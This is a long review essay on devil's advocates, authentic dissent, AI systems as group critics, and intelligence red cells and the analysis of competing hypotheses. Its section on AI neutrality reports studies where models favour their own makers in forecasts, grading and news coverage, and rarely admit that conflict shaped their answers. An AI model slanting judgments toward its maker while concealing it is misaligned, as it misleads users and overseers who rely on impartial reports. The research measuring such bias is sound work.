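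A follow-up experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether the advocate's real opinion made a difference. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and a dissenter who worked for the researchers typed the same script every time. In one version she simply disagreed. In three others she played devil's advocate, and the group knew that she agreed with her arguments, knew that she disagreed with them, or did not know what she thought. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Those with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those with any devil's advocate, including the one known to agree with her arguments.

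Neither experiment used a question with a correct answer. As with Greenwald's students, balanced thoughts are not evidence of better judgment, nor is a long list of solutions evidence that a group would pick the right one. The scripted advocate also could not respond to what participants wrote, whereas a capable advocate in a meeting follows up when someone dodges the question.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to study what information groups choose to read. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Half of the groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to stop groups from seeking mainly information that supported their favourite, and it seems to have worked partly by making members less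 confident. At the company, real disagreement could decide whether the committee asks the testers for the list of attacks that failed or the list of attacks they had no time to try.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later tested whether real disagreement also leads to correct choices. Students played a committee choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided the facts so each member saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. Members each stated a preference on their own, and the researchers used those preferences to form groups of three.

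| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All three members had seen all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members preferred different wrong candidates | 46 | 26% |
| One member preferred the best candidate, the others did not | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when every member started out wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with 54%. One group that agreed from the start mentioned no facts. Still, about three quarters of the groups whose members all disagreed and were all wrong failed to find the best pilot, and their advantage over the unanimous groups was barely statistically significant. Having one member who was already right helped far more. Stasser and Titus tried something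 similar in 1985 and found no benefit from disagreement, although their method of creating it worked less well.

### Why people discount a role

A sincere objection is evidence that a plan is flawed, even before anyone has heard the argument. Suppose one in ten competent reviewers would object to a sound release plan and four in ten to a flawed one. If the company's staff think there is a 20% chance the plan is flawed and pick a reviewer at random, an objection should raise that figure to 50%, because an objection is four times as likely if the plan is flawed. A devil's advocate would object to either plan, so their objection should leave the figure at 20% until they say something the staff had not considered.

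It therefore makes sense to give an assigned advocate's arguments somewhat less weight. But the group in Nemeth's follow-up experiment knew that one of the advocates believed her own arguments, so by this reasoning she should have had as much influence as the sincere dissenter. People seem to give arguments less weight than that reasoning justifies when they know the speaker is playing a part. Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can change the mind of a person who is acting, so the others don't really try, and that someone playing a role doesn't show the courage it takes to stand alone. She makes the same point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*.

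The discount suggests that a group can use the role well by judging an advocate's objections on whether it can check them. For example, the group can check whether the testers had two days instead of ten no matter who raises it, but "I have a bad feeling about March" is informative only if the speaker actually has that feeling.

### The cost of real dissent

An organisation cannot order people to disagree sincerely, which is Klocke's reason for studying substitutes. A company that hires people who believe in its products may find that nobody on a release committee favours delay, and may have to look outside for a sincere critic. Nemeth describes how the Catholic Church, which no longer had a devil's advocate, heard the journalist Christopher Hitchens argue against sainthood for Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud. Hitchens meant his objections, though the Church decided they were irrelevant.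 The company's nearest equivalent to Hitchens is the regulator's staff.

Dissenters inside an organisation also risk their reputation by speaking up. Nicholson and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated a partner as more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported the rater's own preference. The head of testing therefore has a reason to keep quiet about the two days even if nobody would punish her for raising them.

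In real management teams, disagreement often does harm. The meta-analysis by De Dreu and Weingart found that teams with more conflict over the work itself tended to perform worse, which contradicted the textbooks of the time. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, report that disagreement about strategy among top managers damages their relationships and disrupts the exchange of information it is supposed to improve. Most such findings are correlations, and poor performance can itself cause disagreement. According to a newer meta-analysis, *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, the link between conflict and performance varies widely across settings. Still, the laboratory groups that benefited from dissent were made up of people who had just met and would not work together again, so their results may not carry over to management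 teams.

In principle, an assigned role makes it easier to criticize colleagues, because they can attribute the criticism to the job. This is also part of the appeal of standing units that challenge an agency's conclusions, and of having an AI system write the objections. But the lower satisfaction in Schweiger's groups suggests that the role does not remove friction within the group.

An assigned devil's advocate and real disagreement can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two options over several rounds, in a test of whether they would keep backing a losing one. Groups backed the losing option less when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Stopping is not always the better decision, since some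 failing projects recover, and the article discusses whether the groups acted rationally. The combination fits McCauley's cases, in which some advisers had doubts and needed a reason to voice them.

### A devil's advocate against a hidden profile

In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) assigned a devil's advocate to teams whose members each held a critical clue. These teams made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also reported more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues advise managers to use the technique only in teams already used to constructive criticism. They also warn that similar experiments point to a smaller benefit when the facts that favour the best option are more deeply hidden.

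The invented committee shows why this could happen. If the head of testing plays devil's advocate, she can argue from the two days of testing, but she knows nothing about the Welsh problem or the team that starts in May. Her colleagues will mention these only if she asks or her objections remind them. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which each of three members had to argue for one candidate and against the other two. The members shared more of the facts that only one of them knew, but their groups chose no better than groups without assigned roles.

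Klocke's experiment had a similar outcome. Training that explained the mistakes groups usually make and let groups experience them in an exercise led members to discuss more facts and favour their first choice less, but it did not improve their decisions. Groups whose members disagreed at the outset decided better, but only if they had not had the training.

One simpler change that has improved decisions in hidden-profile experiments is to have members state their preferences later. In a study that Nicholson and colleagues cite, 40% of groups found the best option when members exchanged facts before saying what they favoured, compared with 7% when they began with their preferences. The difference is about as large as the one between unanimous groups and groups with a dissenter, and the delay doesn't require anyone to play a role or fall out with a colleague.

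The other exercise resembles a premortem. Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that their hiring decision had gone badly wrong, explain why, and consider what they could do about it. These groups exchanged more information and chose better candidates. This is firmer evidence than the flu-plan study because the task had a correct answer. The exercise may work better than a single advocate because every member has to look for the flaw, starting from the facts that only they know. On the company's committee, the head of operations would only have to ask herself how an attack in April could go unnoticed.

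## Can an AI system supply the dissenting view?

A human devil's advocate often argues without conviction, and a sincere dissenter risks her standing with colleagues. An AI system has no career or friendships to protect, and it can argue for any side on request. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) were the first to try a large language model in this role, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

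The researchers put 350 people into 120 small groups and asked them to predict whether real criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw a computer program's prediction, discussed the case with the group and then voted. The researchers had deliberately trained the program on biased data. It was right in 66% of cases overall but in only 48% of those involving Black defendants with few earlier crimes. Groups therefore had to judge when to trust it, and the same team had earlier found that groups do this worse than individuals.

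The AI critic had four versions. It argued against either the group's majority or the program's prediction, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. Only the version that argued against the program and kept replying made groups clearly more accurate. The gain was at most about 7 percentage points, or half a case in every eight. It only just passed the usual test for statistical significance, and since the researchers tried four versions, the chance that at least one would pass by luck was as high as 19%.

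The AI critics that argued against the majority, as a human devil's advocate does, had no clear effect. Only 17 groups had the version that kept replying, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The groups with the most successful critic were the most accurate, but like Schweiger's groups they did not enjoy it, and they gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork.

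### Drawing out what members know

Two larger experiments gave groups hidden-profile tasks. Neither AI system was given the facts that members held, so it could help only by changing how people talked. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), groups chose a host city for a sporting event. The AI facilitator asked quiet members to contribute and kept a tally of pros and cons, but it did not argue against anyone. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 414 people in 138 groups chose a candidate for a university post. The AI system could send a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, or, when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast, a devil's-advocate argument for another candidate.

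| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 138 groups of three |
| What members' own facts favoured | The same wrong city for everyone | A different candidate for each member |
| When the AI system sent messages | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When it rated a message as likely to help |
| Best choice without help | 31% | 33% |
| Best choice with the AI system | 23% | 57% |

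The AI facilitator in the city experiment got people to share more. In 61% of its groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups without help. But its groups chose no better: 23% picked the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had simply counted the good and bad points that came up, 63% would have picked the best city, but they gave more weight to facts about the city they already favoured. A human facilitator did not improve groups' choices either.

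In the hiring experiment, the AI system sent its messages either privately to each member or to the whole group. Both methods raised the number of correct groups from 15 to 26 out of 46. Participants preferred the shared messages, and some who got private ones disliked that everyone was reading something different.

The members' starting positions may explain why only one of the two systems helped. In each hiring group, the three members leaned towards different candidates, so one of them already had facts that favoured the best candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups with such a member did far better even without help. In the city experiment, nobody started out right. The company's release committee, whose three members all lean towards March, is in the same position.

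Córdova and colleagues tested the three kinds of message only as a bundle, so nobody can tell how much the devil's advocate added. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI system were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from persuading the third member in groups where two were already right. The value of an AI system's objection to the March release could therefore depend on whether anyone on the committee already has a reason to agree with it.

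### Speaking up for a junior colleague

An AI system might also protect a person who disagrees but is afraid to speak. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), with 96 Korean participants in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In two business decisions, the instructions steered the seniors towards safe choices and the junior towards a bolder option. The junior believed the seniors would decide her bonus.

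Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI system raised its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell which objections came from their colleague.

| Juniors' ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Counterarguments only | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
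|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The channel meant to protect juniors made them feel less safe. They had to follow the discussion while deciding what to send and when, and then they watched the group pass over their ideas. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors who had only the counterarguments were happier, apparently because they were no longer the only source of disagreement. These averages come from just 12 juniors for each kind of help.

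Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Neither option was objectively right, so the study measured how dissent felt, not whether it improved decisions. It does show that anonymity can hide useful information. When an AI system passes on the head of testing's doubt as its own, her colleagues no longer know that the person who ran the tests is worried. This would do less damage if the system kept to claims they can check, such as the two days of testing.

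### Standing in for people who are absent

If the regulator's staff are not available, the company could ask an AI system to play them. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, tried something similar with 45 design students redesigning a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. An AI agent raised objections on behalf of residents and city staff. Students who faced it edited an average of 1.93 of their ideas, compared with 0.53 for students who reflected on their own. Students who instead worked through written questions about conflicts between residents and city staff edited 1.60, which is not reliably fewer than with the agent. Han and Martelaro warn that the agent could not show how common or important its objections were among real residents.

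A simulated opponent may also concede more easily than a real one. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used records of 100 human groups discussing a logic puzzle. The puzzle shows four cards and asks which ones to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The correct answer is the cards showing a vowel or an odd number, and most people get it wrong. Shao replaced each participant with an AI agent that started from that person's answer, and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

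Of the 45 groups in which every human spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. The agents agreed in 85% of those groups when the model ran in its ordinary chat mode, and in 96% when it reasoned at length before answering. Only about a third of the agents in chat mode and a sixth in reasoning mode kept their assigned answer throughout. Agents running on a second model also agreed more often than the humans did.

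Agreement did not reliably mean that a group was right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the models could not recall the well-known solution. Nearly all the groups in reasoning mode still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Telling the agents to stay in role made them agree less often, but reminding them of their starting answer at every turn did not help further.

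Shao found the reverse in a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI to hire people, where the agents held on to their opinions more stubbornly than the students did. The comparison covered only five groups, so it is only a hint. If it holds up, an AI system playing the regulator could concede too soon on whether the tests were adequate, a question with a correct answer, and hold out too long on how much safety is worth three months of lost sales. The company's staff could still use the rehearsal to find arguments they had missed, but they could not learn from it whether the real regulator would accept a compromise.

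### Agents that speak for the public

An agent should do better if it first asks the person it represents, just as couples predicted each other's answers better after asking. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on AI policy in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and the AI developer Google DeepMind, hope that agents could bring public opinion into discussions that are too technical, numerous or confidential for most people to join.

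Each of the 746 American participants went through three procedures in random order. Each procedure covered a different AI safety topic, and the task was to split a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. In one procedure, participants argued their own case in a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, an AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself.

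Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when a single system decided. They considered the first two arrangements about equally fair. They generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said, although one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

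This is evidence of faithfulness as judged by the person represented, which is also the standard in Rapoport's rule. Participants could check the agent against their own views, but not against the arguments they would have thought of during a live discussion. The budget they preferred shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part themselves, and by 13.9 when an agent took part for them. An agent that relies on an earlier interview would miss such a change. The experiment also didn't include a discussion among several people, so it can't show whether the agents reached the result that their owners would have reached together.

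An agent can also represent one person accurately and still distort the outcome for the group. Before recruiting people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented invented members of the public. The final budget came closer to a person's wishes if that person told the agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Agents had more influence if they spoke later, and those built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four other companies' models. If the company and the regulator negotiated through agents, the side with the better model or the blunter instructions could gain ground without better arguments.

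The agents agreed too easily at first, as Shao's did. When Anthis and colleagues let them write policies in ordinary language, each of the 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another, which sustained the disagreement.

### Is an AI system neutral about AI?

A devil's advocate does not have to be neutral, but a group that relies on an AI system to find flaws in plans needs to know whether the system examines some plans less thoroughly than others. This matters especially for AI risk, because a company would probably use its own model to criticise that model's release.

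Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models the same question several times, changing only a detail that should not affect the answer. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was their maker, Anthropic, than when it was OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The pattern was similar for a question on whether language models would lead to human-level AI, which is closer to a forecast about AI risk.

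Another of their tests resembles the work of a critic reading a safety report. Coding agents graded texts that one model had written but that were presented under different models' names. Every agent gave higher marks to texts labelled with the names of more capable models. Anthropic's agent also favoured texts labelled as Claude's over texts labelled as GPT's, and OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT label on one of two sets of texts. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

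Some models are also biased towards their makers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The researchers found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. xAI's models were the most biased, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 1 means that a model always defends its maker and condemns every other company. The bias was too subtle to notice in a single conversation, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they intended it.

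Neither team asked a model to attack a claim that an AI system is safe, and Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they measured were small. A model told to attack the March plan might do so vigorously no matter who made it. The company can check by borrowing their method and giving the model the same release plan twice, once under the company's own name and once under a rival's, then comparing the objections. If the version with the rival's name draws more or sharper criticism, the company should switch to a model from another maker or hide the names.

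That check would not reveal a bias that applies to every AI company alike. If models tend to underrate or overrate the dangers of AI in general, the two lists of objections would match and both would be skewed. To detect such a bias, the company would need critics who did not learn their views from a similar training process, such as the regulator's staff.

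## Do red cells improve intelligence analysis?

An AI company can ask its regulator for criticism based on different assumptions, but an intelligence agency can show its secret assessments to few outsiders. Some agencies have therefore created red cells, whose staff work full time challenging the agency's conclusions from inside. A devil's advocate in a meeting argues against one plan for an hour, mostly from what she already knows. Red cell staff can spend weeks on a question that nobody else has raised, read the raw reports themselves, and send a paper to senior officials without first getting the agreement of the analysts they criticise.

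### Units that grew out of failures

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and Israel's leaders realised only that day that war was imminent. According to Bar (2024), in *7 October*, Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt's generals thought as Israeli generals did, so it expected no attack until Egypt had the mobile air defences it needed to occupy most of the Sinai desert. Israeli analysts disregarded information that Egypt wanted only to erase the humiliation of its 1967 defeat and hold on to the banks of the Suez Canal. Intelligence officers call this mistake mirror imaging. It is a failure of perspective-taking, because the analysts trusted the view they imagined the enemy held over what they had learned about the enemy.

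A commission led by the judge Shimon Agranat investigated the failure. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*, the commission's recommendation led the Israeli army to set up a devil's-advocate unit to examine competing explanations. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

The American version also followed a surprise attack. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet created a small group called the Red Cell to write papers that ordinary analysts would not. Most of its work is secret, but WikiLeaks published two of its memos in 2010. One was about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, since some Americans had gone abroad to take part in attacks. The memo didn't forecast that this would happen, so nobody could give it a Brier score.

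After missing a real attack in 2001, American agencies made the opposite mistake in 2002, concluding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons when it did not. Congress responded in 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies carried out "alternative analysis" where appropriate. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* describes the act as a mandate for analysts to use structured analytic techniques, set procedures for working through an intelligence question. The Director's office also issued nine standards for analysts, which *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* lists. One requires analysis of alternatives, and another accurate judgments.

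### Procedures for every analyst

Structured analytic techniques let people outside the red cell do its job too. The U.S. government handbook *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) sorts them into three groups. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments explicit, for example by listing every assumption behind a judgment and checking each one. Contrarian techniques challenge the current view, and include devil's advocacy and "Team A/Team B" exercises, in which two teams argue for rival explanations. Imaginative techniques, such as writing several scenarios for a country's future, help analysts look for possibilities they have not considered. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who trained analysts, saw alternative and challenge analysis as the main remedy for the mental traps described in CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts*, including pressure from policymakers.

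*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reports that a third of 80 analysts had never used structured analytic techniques. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a pilot study for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found little systematic evaluation of the techniques, so they read a sample of secret reports. Six of 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 clearly used a technique, as did 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which writes for the whole intelligence community, and 8 of 20 reports by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2013. Analysts told the researchers that the techniques took too long for reports with short deadlines.

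Most reports that used no technique forecast only that present trends would continue, and did not question the assumptions behind that forecast. Reports that used one covered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgments more clearly. Artner and colleagues did not check which reports had turned out to be right, and they warned against generalising from so small a sample. The wider range is also partly a result of the method, since a report that uses scenarios has to describe more than one outcome. Analysts may also choose such techniques for questions that already seem to have several possible outcomes.

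Two of the reports had weaknesses also seen in laboratory studies. One described a Team A/Team B exercise but did not make clear whether the teams believed their positions or had been told to argue them. This matters, as it does with a dissenter in a meeting, because real disagreement between analysts is evidence that the question is open. The other report set out scenarios from a foreign government's point of view, and readers could not tell whether the agencies had information about that government's thinking or the analysts had imagined it.

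### How analysts compare competing hypotheses

The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The same evidence often fits several explanations, so Heuer had analysts look for evidence that is hard to reconcile with one or more of them.

1. List all the possible explanations, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the evidence that bears on them, including things one would expect to see but does not.
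3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the explanations apart, and reconsider the list of explanations.
5. Add up the inconsistencies. The explanation with the fewest is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few crucial items were wrong or misleading.
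7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

The Israeli error of 1973 makes a simple example.

| Evidence | Egypt is only holding an exercise | Egypt will try to retake Sinai | Egypt will seize the canal bank and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its troops gather near the canal | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
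| It has no mobile air defences | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Reports describe a limited war aim | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Inconsistencies | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The troops fit every explanation, so the analyst drops the first row in step 4. The limited attack ranks first because nothing contradicts it. In the full version, an inconsistent item counts one point and a highly inconsistent one counts two, adjusted for the item's credibility. If the analyst has little faith in the reports of a limited aim, those reports count 0.7 instead of 1, and the limited attack still ranks first.

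Without the last column, an analyst would compare only an exercise and a full invasion, find one inconsistency for the exercise and two for the invasion, and conclude that Egypt would not attack. Israel made this mistake. The table can make a comparison between explanations more rigorous, but someone first has to think of the right one, which in 1973 meant taking Egypt's stated aims seriously.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

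Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half for a half-day course on the technique and told them to use it. The other half had no course and worked however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and how common twelve traits were in each, such as being under 40 or practising a religion. They also knew which of the traits the man had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives the probabilities. For each tribe, one multiplies its share of the population by the chances that a member would match the man on each trait, then compares the four results.

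| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Traits on which fewer than half the tribe match the man | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Probability from the traits alone | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| Probability from traits and population | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

The right answer is Conda. But an analyst who counts a trait as inconsistent when fewer than half the tribe match the man gets a three-way tie, with Dengo, the second most likely tribe, in last place. Under this method, a trait that 10% of a tribe share counts the same as one that 40% share. The technique also has no step for the size of the tribes. Someone who weighed every trait perfectly but forgot the population would choose Acanda, the least likely of the four.

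The trained analysts did no better than the untrained analysts. Nine of 25 chose Conda, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer, and guessing would have produced about one in four. Twenty of the trained analysts ranked at least two tribes equal. Only 3 trained analysts used the population figures, compared with 13 untrained analysts. When the researchers asked the same analysts for probabilities, the trained group's were less coherent and slightly less accurate.

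The training did make analysts more likely to use all twelve traits, to consider which traits best separated the tribes, and to check how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions. Fifteen trained analysts made that last check, compared with one untrained analyst. But most trained analysts did not follow the central rule, which was to choose based on inconsistent evidence alone. Five followed it, while 19 also counted evidence in a tribe's favour. Nine trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow reached the conclusion that followed from it.

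The experiment therefore tested the technique as analysts use it after a short course, and they may need more practice. Analysts also received the four explanations in advance, so the experiment could not show whether the technique helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which is how it might have helped in 1973. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are less clear, with unreliable and sometimes deceptive sources, and see no reason to expect the technique to do better there. Their argument is reasonable for weighing evidence but less convincing for finding explanations, because the tribes task didn't test that.

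Earlier tests of the technique, which Artner and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment in 2000 and had little effect in another. A 2004 experiment found that Heuer's technique reduced confirmation bias only in people with no intelligence background. Both studies were small and tested individuals, whereas agencies hope the technique will help groups.

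*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues) later tested the technique on 191 law students who read about a criminal suspect. Some learned the technique and others received general information about bias. Each could then ask six questions from a list of 24. Across six experiments, including this one, the full technique has had little or no overall benefit for the quality of judgment, and may have harmed it in some cases.

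Agencies that recommend the technique do not always describe it the same way. *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, a British defence intelligence handbook from 2013, tells analysts to score how likely each piece of evidence would be if the explanation were true, then add up the scores. Analysts trained on the handbook would believe they were using Heuer's technique, but this method is closer to Bayes' theorem and counts evidence in favour of an explanation, which Heuer's rule ignores.

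### Correcting one bias with another

In *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argue that the trouble lies in how the techniques were developed. Intelligence practitioners noticed a kind of mistake and devised a procedure against it, and agencies adopted the procedure because it seemed sensible. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson defended this approach, writing that a technique has "face validity" if it targets a proven flaw in human thinking and appears to work. In 2009 Heuer noted that no part of the American intelligence community had the authority or money to test the techniques systematically. When Artner and colleagues interviewed officials in 2014, no agency was routinely measuring the techniques' effects.

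Chang and colleagues think this is dangerous because most biases have an opposite. Analysts can be overconfident or underconfident, and can cling to an old view or abandon it too quickly. A push against overconfidence can harm people who do not need it, like the well-calibrated forecaster who dropped from 70% to 50%. An agency cannot know whether it has corrected an error or replaced it with another unless it measures both the starting point and the size of the push.

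*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials. But an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts, cited in Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found that analysts were too cautious, so events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. Analysts may be cautious because a vague forecast protects them from blame. If both findings hold generally, a warning against overconfidence would help the officials who read a report more than the analysts who write it.

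Kelly and Mandel observed an overcorrection directly. They gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a commercial online course of three to four hours, which included tests with feedback and a premortem for each answer. Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about city populations. For some questions, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true figure. For others, they judged whether a statement was true, such as that one city was larger than another, and said how sure they were.

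At the start, the analysts' ranges were too narrow, a form of overconfidence, and the course improved them. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts began less sure than their answers justified and ended even less sure. Improvement on one task was not associated with improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general, rather than better at judging what they knew. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone would not obviously make underconfident people even less confident. The result also casts doubt on the simplest reading of the experiments in which looking for reasons to be wrong reduced overconfidence, because those experiments mostly started with overconfident people.

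The second objection is that the techniques could increase random error. Filling in a table for twelve traits and four tribes takes 48 ratings, and analysts have to decide what "consistent" means. One may take it to mean that the evidence would be likely if the explanation were true, and another that the explanation is likely given the evidence. In the British experiment, only 1 of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently across the traits, compared with 4 of the 9 untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Averaging is a simpler remedy for random error. When the researchers adjusted the analysts' probabilities to follow the rules of probability and then averaged them across people, accuracy improved substantially.

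Politics can push agencies back and forth in the same way, because they may be blamed for whichever mistake they made last. Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011). After September 2001, a procedure that made analysts quicker to suspect the worst would have looked like a good reform, but in 2002 it would have made the error over Iraq's weapons worse. Their proposed remedy begins with measures of accuracy that rival political camps accept in advance.

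### Benefits other than accuracy

Supporters of the techniques reply that intelligence reports have purposes besides accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured Intelligence Analysis for the Modern Military*, accepts that gains in accuracy may be modest or depend on circumstances, and argues that the techniques are valuable mainly because they let others see and challenge the reasoning. When a report turns out to be wrong, reviewers can find the entry in a table of evidence that misled the analyst, but they can learn little from a judgment based on intuition alone. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) also lists better teamwork and documented reasoning as aims of the techniques.

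This argument is partly convincing. In the British experiment, the researchers could compare the trained analysts' conclusions with their tables and find the nine that did not match. But a record is useful only if it shows how people reached their conclusions, and in those nine cases it did not. An analyst can also decide first and fill in the table afterwards, and Artner and colleagues warn that the techniques do little good as a box-ticking exercise.

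A wider range of outcomes is useful in itself to officials who have to prepare. Artner and colleagues compare this kind of analysis to the work of football scouts, who help a coach cope with the other team instead of predicting who will win. An official who has read about a small chance of a coup, for example, can draw up an evacuation plan. Philip Tetlock's experiments in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that working through scenarios made people's predictions less accurate, but Heuer and Pherson answered that agencies use scenarios to outline several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen. Both can be right if nobody reads the scenarios as forecasts. But many officials want a single answer, and Artner and colleagues doubt that senior readers have time to follow several opposing outcomes without a clear conclusion.

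*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes combining the structured techniques with forecasting methods. An analyst could use a table to identify the possible explanations and the evidence that separates them, then give each explanation a probability that colleagues can later score.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

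A red cell's warnings can be correct and still not affect decisions. In the three weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the head of the Israeli devil's-advocate unit warned four times that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were papers sent to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. According to The Cipher Brief, senior officials ignored both papers, and the unit had by then shrunk to a handful of staff.

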